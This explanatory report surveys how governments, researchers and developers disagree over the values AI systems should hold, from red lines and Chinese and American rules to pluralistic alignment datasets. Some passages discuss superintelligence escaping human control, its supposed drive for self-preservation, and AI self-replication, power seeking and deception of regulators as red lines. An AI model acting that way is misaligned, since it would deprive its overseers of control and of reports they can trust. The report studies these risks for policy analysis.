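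The organisations disagree most about data. The African Union holds that a state should protect and control data generated on its networks, partly to stop foreign companies from taking the data and selling Africans products based on it. ASEAN takes a similar view, according to Turobov and colleagues, while APEC and the G20 want data to cross borders freely. Turobov and colleagues attribute the difference to economic position, since countries with large technology companies gain more from free movement, which would make it a conflict of interests. However, seven ASEAN countries also belong to APEC, and Indonesia belongs to the G20 as well, so the same governments have endorsed both approaches. This is easier to do because neither approach is binding.

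State control of data may protect citizens from companies but not from their own government, as in the dispute between Europe and China. An African journalist may fear the government more than the companies.

Different methods are easiest to accept when a failure stays local, as when one country's rules on credit scoring let a bank discriminate against that country's citizens. If weak testing in one country could allow the release of a dangerous model that people elsewhere can copy, other governments will want evidence that the country's method works as well as theirs. The regional frameworks do not yet provide that evidence.

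## Human survival as a goal that depends on no ideology

Delegates at UNESCO spent weeks arguing over words such as "harmony" and "gender". Some AI researchers hope to avoid such arguments by starting from an aim that no culture rejects. Hiroshi Yamakawa, a Japanese AI researcher, tries this in *Proposing the Post-Singularity Symbiotic Researches*. He uses "singularity" to mean the arrival of superintelligence, AI that surpasses people and comes to dominate the world. He assumes people will not be able to control it, and wants scholars to study how humanity could survive alongside it.

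Yamakawa, Hayashi and Okamoto (2024), in *Toward the Post-Singularity Symbiosis Research*, call this field "ideology-independent" and give it the universal goal of human survival and development. They add that it requires both respect for cultural diversity and global cooperation. Yamakawa concedes that his ideas will "undoubtedly" reflect Japanese culture and may be biased, so he asks people from other cultures to contribute and correct his mistakes. This is an unusual reason for wanting diversity, since most supporters of the diversity claim want to win governments' consent. It is a sensible precaution, but it fits poorly with the claim that the field depends on no culture.

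### What the proposal assumes

Yamakawa predicts that someone will very probably build a superintelligence, because halting development is so difficult. He also predicts that any superintelligence that lasts will try to preserve itself, since a system can achieve almost no goal once it stops existing. Under those conditions, he wants humanity to adapt while keeping its current values "as much as possible".

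He admits that superintelligence may be more than a century away, that humanity may decide to stop developing it, or that someone may learn to control it. He therefore presents his research as a last line of defence. A government that thinks a halt is possible could share his goal but still oppose his research, because planning for life under an uncontrollable AI might make building one seem more acceptable.

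People who accept Yamakawa's predictions could also disagree about methods. He suggests simulating societies of AI agents to learn how a superintelligence might come to care about all intelligent life. He also suggests preparing a worldwide electromagnetic-pulse attack on the superintelligence, or bluffing that humanity has several ways to switch it off. He warns that such measures could destroy trust. Some people would also consider it wrong to deceive a being they hope to live with.

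### Development, dignity and current values

The two parts of "survival and development" can compete. Forethought's *Better Futures* separates humanity's chance of surviving this century from how good the future will be if it does. The essay puts the chance of survival above 80% and the quality of the future below 10% of what it could be. At 80% and 10%, the expected value of the future is 8% of the best possible. Removing every risk to survival would raise this to 10%, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 16%. Someone who accepted these figures might spend more on development than on survival, but would first have to decide what makes a future good.

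Even the definition of survival can depend on what people value. Forethought counts any near-total loss of value as a failure to survive, even if people remain alive. By that definition, a permanent world dictatorship might be a failure to survive for someone who values freedom above everything, but not for someone who values order.

Yamakawa's ten draft principles for human survival leave similar questions open. One is that humanity should "redefine" dignity and basic rights and protect them, even under the control of AI. Both sides in the cloning negotiations appealed to dignity, and nobody had the authority to define it for them. Another is that society should be decentralised so that no single AI can dominate, but a one-party state might reply that central control is safer.

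It is also unclear whose "current values" humanity should keep, and from which year. Since their countries' first surveys, for example, Australians and Pakistanis have moved in opposite directions on how much they value obedience in children. Like the proposal to keep current values, *Super Co-alignment of Human and AI for Sustainable Symbiotic Society* (2025) aims for symbiosis between humans and superintelligence, but it argues that people need to change their values together with AI so that the two can live in harmony.

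### From a universal goal to a Japanese initiative

In June 2025 Yamakawa published *The Intelligence Symbiosis Manifesto*, which asks people to support a future in which humans and AIs protect each other's well-being. He called it "Japan-initiated" and linked it to a Japanese tradition of welcoming robots and other non-human beings as companions. The accompanying plans include helping society adapt to changes in its ethics, so he was no longer trying only to preserve current values. More than 170 people had signed the manifesto by mid-July, according to *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue* (Yamakawa, 2025).

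That month, supporters met in Tokyo to discuss why others hesitated to sign. *The 1st Intelligence Symbiosis Dialogue Report* (2025) lists fear of AI, the speed of its progress, the official positions of AI companies, and culture as reasons. Hitoshi Matsubara, an AI researcher who traced his own support to the cartoon robot Astro Boy, suggested that people in Christian cultures see humans as rulers of the world and find equality with AI hard to accept. Participants also proposed a world of many AIs with different values, like the "eight million gods" of Shinto.

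Culture explains only part of the hesitation. Three of the nine early signatories named in the manifesto work in the United States. One online reader objected that equal coexistence with a superintelligence would require solving alignment or control, which someone from any culture could point out. The cause had also become more demanding, since a person can want humanity to survive without believing that AIs have any well-being to protect. *Emergent Machine Ethics* (Yamakawa and Endo, 2025) presents a choice between keeping AI under human control and an "egalitarian" relationship with it, and few governments would regard that as a neutral question.

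### One goal and two plans

A shared goal can also fail to settle what to do because every way of reaching it costs something else. Suppose the world faces a 1% risk of catastrophe each year. Plan A cuts the risk to 0.5% through intrusive inspections of data centres. Plan B has no inspections and cuts it only to 0.8%. Two states want equally strongly to avoid the catastrophe, but they dislike inspections to different degrees. We can measure the dislike by the extra yearly risk each would accept to avoid them, and add it to the risk that remains:

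| | No plan | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that counts inspections as 0.2 points | 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 | 0.8 |
| State that counts inspections as 0.4 points | 1.0 | 0.5 + 0.4 = 0.9 | 0.8 |

Lower totals are better, so one state prefers Plan A and the other Plan B. A state that counted inspections as exactly 0.3 points would have no preference. The disagreement matters a lot over time, because the chance of getting through 50 years without a catastrophe is about 78% under Plan A, 67% under Plan B and 61% with no plan.

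Both states still prefer either plan to none, so they have something to bargain over. The state that wants Plan A could offer the other a benefit worth a little more than 0.1 points. But if the other state counted inspections as 0.6 points, Plan A would score 1.1, and that state would prefer no plan.

The figure of 0.4 could reflect a moral belief about privacy, a wish to hide military projects or a fear that inspectors will steal trade secrets. If the problem is theft, an inspection method that reveals less might reduce the figure to 0.25, and both states would then prefer Plan A. Better methods would do little to lower the figure for a government that objects to any foreign supervision.

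In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2018) discuss a more extreme version of Plan A. If superintelligence made it cheap and easy to build a weapon that could destroy humanity, they write, preventing this might require intensive global surveillance. They try to remain neutral between ideologies by asking how superintelligence would change what each should want. For example, if the world economy grew 50 to 75 times larger, 5% of its output could pay everyone $40,000 a year. This would strengthen the case for such an income, however much or little someone cares about equality.

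This approach works best where greater wealth makes it easier to be generous. It is less useful for surveillance. Someone who counts surveillance as 0.9 points today might count it as 0.6 after learning how dangerous the technology is, and would still reject Plan A. People can all change their views in the same direction and still disagree.

### What people would want if they knew more

The American AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should work out humanity's goals instead of receiving them from its programmers. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) begins with a man called Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is inside, but it is in box B. Giving Fred box A would not help him, because he would have chosen box B if he had known where the diamond was.

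Yudkowsky wanted an AI to extend this reasoning to all of humanity. It would estimate what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were closer to the people they wished to be, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agreed. A strong, clear preference held by 10% of people might outweigh a weak, confused one held by 60%. If the wishes were too chaotic to predict, the AI should stop safely rather than guess.

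Yudkowsky's proposal leaves room for moral progress, unlike Yamakawa's call to keep current values. Yudkowsky thought future people might be as horrified by something we consider normal as we are by slavery. He also wanted to give rival groups no reason to fight over the first superintelligence. He imagined members of al-Qaeda programming one and asked what advice he and they could give each other. Neither his atheism nor their faith in the Quran would persuade the other side. But each could advise the other to include everyone and let the AI work out what people would want if they knew more, since each side expected to be proved right.

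The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* names two main problems with the program it describes. It would be extremely difficult to build, and human values may not converge. An Australian parent and a Pakistani parent might learn every relevant fact and still disagree about children's obedience. The AI would then have to leave the question unresolved, which might suit people who benefit from the existing arrangement.

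The procedure also makes assumptions about how people learn what is right. Some religious believers expect to learn it from revelation and would not trust an AI's estimate of what their wiser selves would want. Yudkowsky answers that if a scripture is true, people who knew more would discover this. But he concedes that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision".

Governments would have the more practical objection that they could not check the result. Politicians have often claimed to know what the people would want if they understood their real interests. Yudkowsky himself says that nobody should believe a politician who makes this claim about Fred while Fred protests. He hoped that an AI could do better, but thought someone might need to inspect its conclusions before it acted on them. Each government would presumably want a say in choosing that person.

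### The common good principle

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested that developers commit early to a "common good principle". According to *Superintelligence 28*, a discussion guide to the book, the principle would allow them to build superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity and "in the service of widely shared ethical ideals". Bostrom thought early agreement would be easier because nobody yet knew who would gain most.

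The principle makes one claim about who should benefit and another about values. The first is easier to defend and to make specific. Bostrom and colleagues point out that a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI would share the risk of a superintelligence, so fairness gives her a claim to some of the benefits. In the book, Bostrom imagines a company promising to share with all of humanity any profits above, say, a trillion dollars a year, and an accountant could check whether it kept that promise.

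"Widely shared ethical ideals" are harder to apply. Helping one's own group is a widely shared ideal, and a government could cite it to justify keeping a superintelligence for its own citizens. Developers can also endorse the principle without changing their plans. OpenAI's stated mission is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity, but people still argue about whether its conduct serves that mission.

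The uncertainty that was supposed to make agreement easier has also shrunk. When Bostrom wrote, it was less clear where the leading companies would be. American and Chinese officials now know that their countries are much more likely than others to build the most powerful systems, so they have less reason to agree to share.

### Gabriel's three routes

Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at Google DeepMind, argued in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) that aligning an AI requires principles that are fair to people who disagree, and does not require finding the true moral theory first. He discussed three ways to find such principles.

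One approach is to look for an overlapping consensus on principles, for which Gabriel considered human rights the most promising candidate. The main objection is that such principles cover too little. Governments drew up human rights mainly to protect people from abuse, so these rights do not settle most of what an AI assistant has to decide, such as how frankly to discuss a user's religion.

Another approach uses Rawls's "veil of ignorance", in which people choose principles without knowing their own nationality, wealth or beliefs, so they cannot favour themselves. Gabriel thought they would want AI to be safe and under human control, and would care how it affected the worst-off. Bostrom and colleagues argue similarly that most people would rather be certain of controlling their own life than have a 10% chance of controlling ten people's lives.

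The result depends on how people behind the veil deal with risk. Suppose one AI policy gives half the population 10 units of benefit and the other half 2, while another gives everyone 5. The economist John Harsanyi argued that people should choose the policy with the higher average, which is the first (6 against 5). Rawls would have chosen the second, because the worst-off get 5 instead of 2. In five experiments with 2,508 participants, Laura Weidinger, Gabriel and colleagues found that people who did not know their own position were more likely to choose an AI assistant that helped the worst-off. This is some evidence for Rawls's prediction, but the experiments only hid people's position in a small game, not their religion. A devout person may think that faith, above all, should not be ignored when choosing principles.

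The remaining approach is social choice, which combines people's actual views by voting or some other method. Nobody has to forget their religion, but someone must decide whose views count, how to measure them and how to combine them. The dispute over the Moral Machine showed how much it matters how views are measured.

Adding up the views can also produce no clear winner. Suppose three equally large groups rank what an AI should put first:

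| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Safety | Liberty | Growth |
| Group 2 | Liberty | Growth | Safety |
| Group 3 | Growth | Safety | Liberty |

Two-thirds prefer safety to liberty and two-thirds prefer liberty to growth, but two-thirds also prefer growth to safety. Whichever value the AI puts first, a majority would prefer another. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining rankings can always meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Voting can still be useful, but someone has to choose the voting rule, and that choice can decide the outcome.

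### Is pluralism just another doctrine?

Some traditions reject the respect for many ways of life that most liberals consider neutral. If a community believes that God has told everyone how to live, an AI that presents this belief as one option among many contradicts it. Governments with an official ideology can raise a similar objection. Chinese and American rules for AI models reflect different ideas of what a model should be neutral about. The objection applies to Yamakawa's principles of survival, which include respect for diversity, and to Gabriel's assumption that people who disagree owe one another fair terms.

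Rawls replied by separating political cooperation from beliefs about the whole of life. A believer can think every other faith is false and still refuse to impose their own by force, and the reasons may come from the faith itself. John Locke argued that forced belief cannot save anyone's soul, and Pakistan's foreign minister defended freedom of conscience in 1948 on Islamic grounds. So people can support political pluralism without becoming value pluralists.

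In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls extended this tolerance to some non-liberal societies. He imagined a Muslim country called Kazanistan that reserves its highest offices for Muslims but consults its minorities and does not persecute them. Rawls, a liberal, still set the limits of this tolerance, and he excluded states that violate basic human rights.

A defender of pluralism can also concede that no arrangement is neutral and argue that a pluralist one lets more people live by their convictions than the rule of any single doctrine would. That is a good argument for anyone who cares about other people's convictions. Someone who cares only that the truth prevails may still accept a modus vivendi, because trying to impose the truth on other countries would probably fail. Advanced AI could remove this reason to compromise, since a government that expected to build the first superintelligence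 might think it would soon be able to impose its doctrine on everyone.

### Agreeing on what to prevent

People who disagree about a good future may still agree about which disasters to avoid. *Positive Alignment* (Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI should help people flourish as well as keep them safe. But it accepts that avoiding harm is easier to measure and can be justified "regardless of the values at stake". What makes a life good depends partly on culture, and the paper warns that an AI promoting its own idea of a good life could become paternalistic. Yudkowsky had also suggested that preventing an outcome should require less consensus than steering humanity towards one, although he later doubted that programmers should build this rule in at the start.

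The International Dialogues on AI Safety, which began in Britain in October 2023, have followed this narrower approach. Senior Chinese and Western scientists take part as individuals. In Beijing in March 2024, participants signed a statement on five "red lines" that no AI system should cross. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell from the West, and Andrew Yao, Ya-Qin Zhang and the policy scholar Xue Lan from China.

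| Red line | What an AI system must not do |
|---|---|
| Replication or improvement | Copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and help |
| Power seeking | Unduly increase its own power and influence |
| Weapons | Substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction |
| Cyberattacks | Carry out attacks on its own that cause serious financial loss or similar harm |
| Deception | Consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it could cross the other lines |

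Most of these lines avoid conflicts between moral traditions, since Confucians and Christians have equally good reasons to fear an engineered plague. The word "unduly" is the main exception, because people with different politics will disagree about how much influence an AI should have over a ministry or an election. The other difficult words, such as "substantially" and "serious", mostly need a measurement and a threshold.

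The scientists met again in Venice in September 2024 and in Shanghai in July 2025, where they asked governments to agree on red lines that inspectors could verify. The scientists' agreement is encouraging, but it does not show that their governments would agree, because the scientists share a profession, chose to attend, and would not have to give up a military programme.

In September 2025 the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced a wider appeal, the Global Call for AI Red Lines, at the United Nations. More than 70 organisations and more than 200 prominent people signed at the start, including ten Nobel laureates and the former presidents Mary Robinson of Ireland and Juan Manuel Santos of Colombia. Some employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed too, but the heads of those companies did not. The signatories asked governments to agree on red lines, with strong enforcement,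 by the end of 2026.

The call's organisers did not fix a list but offered examples, including AI control of nuclear weapons, lethal autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, AI that impersonates people, and systems that nobody can switch off. Leaving the list open made the call easier to sign, but governments would have to finalise it. If they included mass surveillance, a state that accepted every other item might refuse the whole agreement, which is the kind of scope problem that ended the cloning talks.

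Governments have so far adopted parts of this agenda. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the European Union recognised that AI could pose severe risks by evading human oversight, including by copying itself without permission. The scientists had written something similar in Beijing two months earlier. The signatories also promised to work on thresholds for such risks. China attended but did not sign, and the next summit, in Paris, set no thresholds. The American and Chinese presidents' 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons covers one item on the organisers' list.

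The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. Companies can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which covers four such risks, namely loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A year after the Global Call, governments had not reached the enforceable worldwide agreement it called for.

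Governments that share values may still disagree over these lines because their interests differ. A government gives up nothing it wants by accepting a rule against helping terrorists design a plague, but a ban on AI systems that improve themselves could deprive a leading developer of its fastest route to a better model. The Beijing statement permits such improvement with human approval and help but does not specify whose approval is enough, so a company could approve its own system.

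## Chinese and American rules on the values of AI models

China and the United States have both made rules about how a chatbot should answer questions that red lines would not settle, such as those about Taiwan, abortion or the best form of government. China requires AI services for the public to uphold "core socialist values", while the United States requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral.

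### How China tests for socialist values

Seven Chinese agencies, led by the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services in July 2023. The measures require these services to uphold core socialist values, an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, harmony, freedom, the rule of law and patriotism. Most governments would endorse nearly all of them. The measures are more specific about what a service must not produce, such as content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system, harms China's image or undermines national unity. They also ban material that many other countries restrict, such as incitement to terrorism.

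The measures do not cover models that a company or university keeps for its own use. A public service that could influence opinion must pass a security assessment and register with the regulator. By March 2025, 346 services had registered.

In February 2024 a national standards committee turned the values into a test. Its document lists 31 risks, eight of them violations of core socialist values, and tells developers to prepare questions about each. A service must then meet these targets:

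| Questions | Minimum sample | Target |
|---|---|---|
| On all 31 risks | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers acceptable |
| That the model should refuse | 300 | Refuses at least 95% |
| That the model should answer | 300 | Refuses at most 5% |

The targets allow up to 100 of 1,000 answers to be unacceptable. They also discourage developers from blocking every question about Chinese politics. A developer could meet the 95% target that way, but the service would then refuse too many of the questions it should answer, which cover China's political system, history and culture.

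A national standard with a similar approach took effect in November 2025, and the interim measures remain the basis of the system. Officials also test models themselves. The Financial Times reported in July 2024 that they were questioning models from companies such as ByteDance and Alibaba, often about politically sensitive subjects and President Xi Jinping.

The tests mostly check what a model avoids saying, and a model could probably pass them without preferring socialism to capitalism when discussing economics. This suggests that the government is protecting its power at least as much as a moral outlook, though the two are hard to separate when the ruling party defines the outlook.

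### The American order against "woke" AI

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on 23 July 2025. It requires agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions accurately and indicating uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" means not manipulating answers in favour of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order criticises an image generator that changed the race or sex of popes, Vikings and America's founders. Trump told an audience that Americans "do not want woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

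The two principles can conflict. The order defines DEI to include distorting facts about race or sex, which truth-seeking already rules out. But the definition also covers the "incorporation" of concepts such as systemic racism and unconscious bias, which scholars debate and gather evidence on. If a model accurately summarised research on discrimination in mortgage lending, it would meet the truth-seeking principle, but an official could still classify the summary as DEI.

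In practice, the order requires less than its title suggests. It bars developers from deliberately building partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can easily find out about them. A vendor can meet this transparency requirement by disclosing documents such as the model's standing instructions.

In December 2025, the White House budget office, OMB, told agencies how to apply the order. Its memo, *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), repeats both principles but leaves out the words "such as DEI". Agencies must obtain at least a policy on acceptable use, a summary of the model's training and test results, guidance for users, and a way to report biased answers. They can ask for more, such as results from pairs of prompts on political topics. Hickok (2026), writing for Lawfare, objects that the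 memo lets vendors evaluate themselves.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts for much of the government, proposed stricter terms in March 2026. Mondaq's *AI For Government* (2026) reports that the draft banned "partisan or ideological judgments" and would have stopped vendors from refusing requests because of their own policies. ExecutiveGov's *GSA Issues Draft AI Contract Terms* (2026) reports that the administration was ordering agencies to stop using Anthropic's Claude because of an existing dispute with the Pentagon over the company's restrictions on its use.

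The final clause, in effect since 19 October 2026, is milder. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it no longer bans ideological judgments and only requires contractors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their models answer factual questions accurately and objectively. The government can still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend it at any time. If a contract ends because of a violation, the contractor's liability for the cost of removing the model cannot exceed 25% of the order.

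The Pentagon kept both principles. Its October 2026 guidance gives contractors 15 business days to answer a notice about an apparently biased output, according to MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI*. OMB's memo will lapse in December 2027 without an extension.

The American rules are much narrower than China's. An American company can sell the public a model with any political leaning. A vendor that breaks the federal rules loses the federal government as a customer, whereas a Chinese company that fails its assessment cannot launch its service. The difference could shrink if American developers adjust the models they sell to everyone in order to keep federal contracts.

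### Could one model satisfy both governments?

Most requests, such as fixing a spreadsheet, raise no conflict. But no single answer would satisfy both governments if a user asked how many people died when the Chinese army cleared Tiananmen Square in 1989. Under the truth-seeking principle, a model should give the range of estimates and explain why they are uncertain. A Chinese service that did so would probably get its developer into trouble.

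A company could still use one underlying model for both markets by changing the model's instructions, filters or last stage of training. The American search company Perplexity did something similar in February 2025, when it retrained R1, a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, on about 300 topics that it believed were censored in China.

In *Multi-level Value Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2025), Zeng, Zhu and colleagues, most of them researchers in China, suggest a way to organise such adaptations. They find that no unified framework of values exists, and sort values into three levels: universal, national or industry, and organisational. Higher levels constrain lower ones, so a model could have a shared core and national settings. But governments would have to agree on what belongs in the core, and China is unlikely to accept that it should allow criticism of China's leaders.

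Distrust may be a greater obstacle than the models' answers. OMB lets agencies ask whether any training took place abroad and whether a developer changed a model to comply with a foreign government's rules. GSA's March draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), went further and would have limited contractors to "American AI Systems", defined as those developed and produced in the United States. The final clause still has requirements on foreign origin and control, but contractors need not pass them on to suppliers of open models, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a notice from the law firm Wiley. An agency worried about hidden functions or leaked data would not buy a Chinese model even if every answer were neutral. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their chatbots in mainland China. Few companies therefore have to satisfy both sets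 of rules.

### What studies of models' values have found

In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of Their Creators* (2024), Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues asked language models to describe about 4,000 political figures, without asking for an opinion, and then had each model rate how favourable its description was. Western and non-Western models differed in how favourably they described people involved in geopolitical conflicts. Western models tended to describe figures associated with values such as human rights and multiculturalism more favourably. Companies have since replaced the models tested.

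The same model's answers could also differ by language. Models described critics of Beijing, such as the Hong Kong publisher Jimmy Lai, more favourably in English, and figures close to the Chinese government more favourably in Chinese. A likely reason is that models learn from text published in each language, and the Chinese state controls much of what is published in Chinese. A model can therefore reflect some of a government's views even if its developer did not intend it.

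Research from 2025 and 2026 confirms that the developer's country matters most on topics its government cares about. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, asked Chinese and foreign models 145 questions about Chinese politics. The Chinese models refused more often and gave shorter, less accurate answers. The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, which suggests that political controls explain much of it, rather than a general difference in quality. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported in September 2025 that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as American models. The American government wants other countries to use American AI, so the centre has an interest in that conclusion, but its result is consistent with Pan and Xu's.

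Westwood, Grimmer and Hall (2025) asked more than 10,000 Americans to judge how 24 models answered 30 political questions. Respondents, including many Democrats, saw nearly all the models as leaning left. They saw less slant when the researchers told the models to be neutral. These results give Trump's complaint some support, but the study measured perceived slant, and a true answer can seem slanted to someone who disagrees with it.

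A different method makes the models look better. In November 2025 Anthropic gave its own and rival models 1,350 pairs of requests, such as one to write an essay defending a Democratic policy and one to defend the Republican alternative. It measured how often a model treated the two requests equally well. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94%, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. Anthropic wrote the test and used Claude as the judge, so Hickok's worry about self-evaluation applies to these scores. The scores are still consistent with the results from human judges, because a model can help both parties equally when asked and still lean left when a user asks an open question.

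The format of a question can also change the result. Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found that models answered a political questionnaire differently when they could reply freely than when they had to choose an option, and that their answers also changed with the wording of the instruction. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) describes similar instability in Google's 2022 models, whose answers about religion varied depending on whether they were asked how "important" or how "unimportant" it was. On a question about having homosexual neighbours, a Google model's answers came closest to those of people in Russia and Vietnam. A single survey question is therefore a poor basis for claiming that a model has American or Chinese values.

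A developer's nationality is not a reliable guide to a model's values either. *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research finding that models built for particular regions, including one for Hindi and one for Arabic, tend to be fluent in the local language but still reflect American values. A government that pays for a national model to protect its culture may therefore get only a model that is fluent in its language.

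### The argument that neutrality is impossible

In *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025) argue that no model can be completely neutral. People choose its training text and rate its answers, and they disagree about what neutral means. If a user asks whether inheritance tax is fair, the model can set out arguments on both sides, but those people have influenced which arguments it treats as serious and which it puts first. Refusing to answer is not neutral either, because it usually favours the existing law. A model that gave every view equal space would have to present the claim that vaccines cause autism as equal to the evidence against it.

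Fisher and colleagues follow the philosopher Joseph Raz in treating neutrality as a matter of degree, and they propose several ways to approximate it. In a single answer, a model can decline to take a side, present several reasonable views or disclose its slant. Its developer can publish how it works and make it treat comparable requests alike. A society can also have many models with different slants, so that no one view dominates, though this does little for a person who uses only one of them.

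The American order requires the impossible if "neutral" means having no slant at all. If it means that developers must disclose the slant they deliberately build in, they can comply, and users will know more than they do now, though disclosure will not reveal a slant that developers never noticed. China's rules avoid the problem by openly favouring one set of values, but they exclude everyone who rejects those values.

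### Three kinds of pluralism

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three ways for a model to serve people who disagree. Suppose users in one country ask whether the police should be able to read private messages. Sixty per cent of the population thinks they should only with a court's permission, 30% thinks they never should, and 10% thinks they should whenever they see a need. These are the answers that 100 users would get:

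| Approach | Answers to 100 users |
|---|---|
| Follow the majority (not pluralistic) | 100 in favour of requiring a court's permission |
| Present the range of reasonable views | 100 that explain all the views judged reasonable |
| Adapt to a chosen viewpoint | Whatever fits the viewpoint each user chooses |
| Match the population | About 60 for a court's permission, 30 for never and 10 for whenever needed |

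Presenting the range of views suits a user who wants to think the question through, but the answer may be too long or indecisive for one who wants advice. Someone also still has to decide whether the 10% view is reasonable.

A model that adapts to a user's viewpoint gives the user more control. A devout Catholic could ask for Catholic advice and a Marxist for Marxist advice, but both might hear only what they already believe. A developer would also have to decide which viewpoints to refuse, such as a terrorist group's.

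Matching the population is useful for researchers who want to predict how a country would answer a survey, but it makes less sense for advice. If two users ask the question above, the probability that they get the same answer is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46, so they are more likely than not to get different advice purely by chance. The approach also reproduces the effects of whatever shaped public opinion. If censorship had persuaded 70% of a country's people that the police need no permission, 70 of the 100 users would hear that view from the model too.

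The American order fits the first two kinds of pluralism fairly well. It allows partisan answers when a user asks for them, and a model that presents several views is at least closer to neutral than one that presents a single view. China's measures allow pluralism only within limits. They permit different opinions about food or family life, but a model could not present Taiwanese independence as a reasonable view, however many users held it.

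### A dataset that reproduces views many people reject

Agarwal and colleagues built PLURAL to help developers fit models to the values of different countries. They started with answers from 156,658 people in 92 countries to the World Values Survey and its European counterpart. They kept the questions about what people ought to do and selected 100 people from each of 20 countries, matching each country's mix of sex, age and education.

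Language models then turned each person's answers into realistic requests for advice, paired with one response that fitted the person's values and one that did not. For example, if someone had answered that obedience mattered more in a child than independence, the request might be from a parent asking how to deal with a teenager who ignores the house rules, and the preferred response would recommend firmness. The first version of the dataset has about 500,000 examples.

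Agarwal and colleagues trained separate versions of a small Meta model on the data for India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They compared each version's answers to 900 dilemmas with the findings of a different study of national cultures. Training reduced the gap between the model and the country by amounts ranging from 15.7% for Japan to 27.7% for India. Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by at most 6.3%.

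People in India, Brazil and Japan then compared answers without knowing which model had written them. They judged the retrained model's answer more typical of their country's values 66% of the time. The result for Brazil, 58%, could have been due to chance. The researchers had picked the 36 dilemmas on which the two models differed most, so ordinary users might notice a smaller difference.

The retrained models differed from each other much less than the countries did. They kept only about 18% of the variation between the national profiles, or 30% with another training method. They also barely moved towards each country's views on gender equality. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that the original model's safety training may have limited the change.

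This resistance raises the project's hardest question, which is how to handle controversial values. If a survey respondent said that bribery can be justified, or that men have more right to a job than women, PLURAL contains responses defending that position. Agarwal and colleagues say that they do not impose their own values on the data and leave that decision to others.

That is defensible for a research tool, because researchers can't study how models handle such views if the data leave them out. It would be a bad rule for a product. A woman in a country where most men oppose her right to work may turn to a chatbot because she wants a different opinion from her neighbours', and a model that matches the national average would give her the same one. On many values, people disagree more within countries than between them, so such a model would often be wrong about its user's values.

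### Asking the public

A developer could also ask people which rules a model should follow. Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried this in 2023, as Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) describe in *Collective Constitutional AI*. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to reflect the population's age, sex, income and region, voted on statements about how an AI should behave and could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements.

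The researchers divided participants into two groups by how they had voted and kept the statements that both groups supported. Each group rejected some of the other's priorities, so the researchers dropped a statement that put the common good before individual rights and another that put individual liberty before collective welfare. They turned the remaining statements into a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses during training to criticise and improve its own answers. About half of its ideas overlapped with those in Anthropic's existing constitution. A model trained on the public's constitution showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and performed about as well on tests of language and mathematics.

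The exercise shows that ordinary people can write usable rules, at least when they come from one country and the organisers drop whatever divides the participants. Anthropic kept control of the result, and in March 2024 it added one principle from the project, about respect for disability rights, to the constitution of the Claude models it sold.

In *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, Mushkani (2026) argues that projects of this kind often collect people's preferences without giving them authority over the design. He mentions Anthropic's exercise as one attempt to represent many views, and draws his examples from city planning. In one project, participants from 30 community organisations proposed 634 ideas about good public spaces, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. People then compared pairs of images, and the researchers used majority voting to turn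 their judgments into training data for an image generator. People preferred the new model's images more often than the old one's, but many comparisons ended without a preference. Some people may have thought the answer depended on who was using the space, which a majority vote between two images cannot record.

Mushkani accepts that every AI system has to simplify. He objects when people can complain about a model's answers but cannot change the categories behind them. He wants records of disagreement and a right to appeal. A developer could provide both without letting the public run the company. His examples all come from urban projects, and he does not claim to have tested whether his proposals produce better models.

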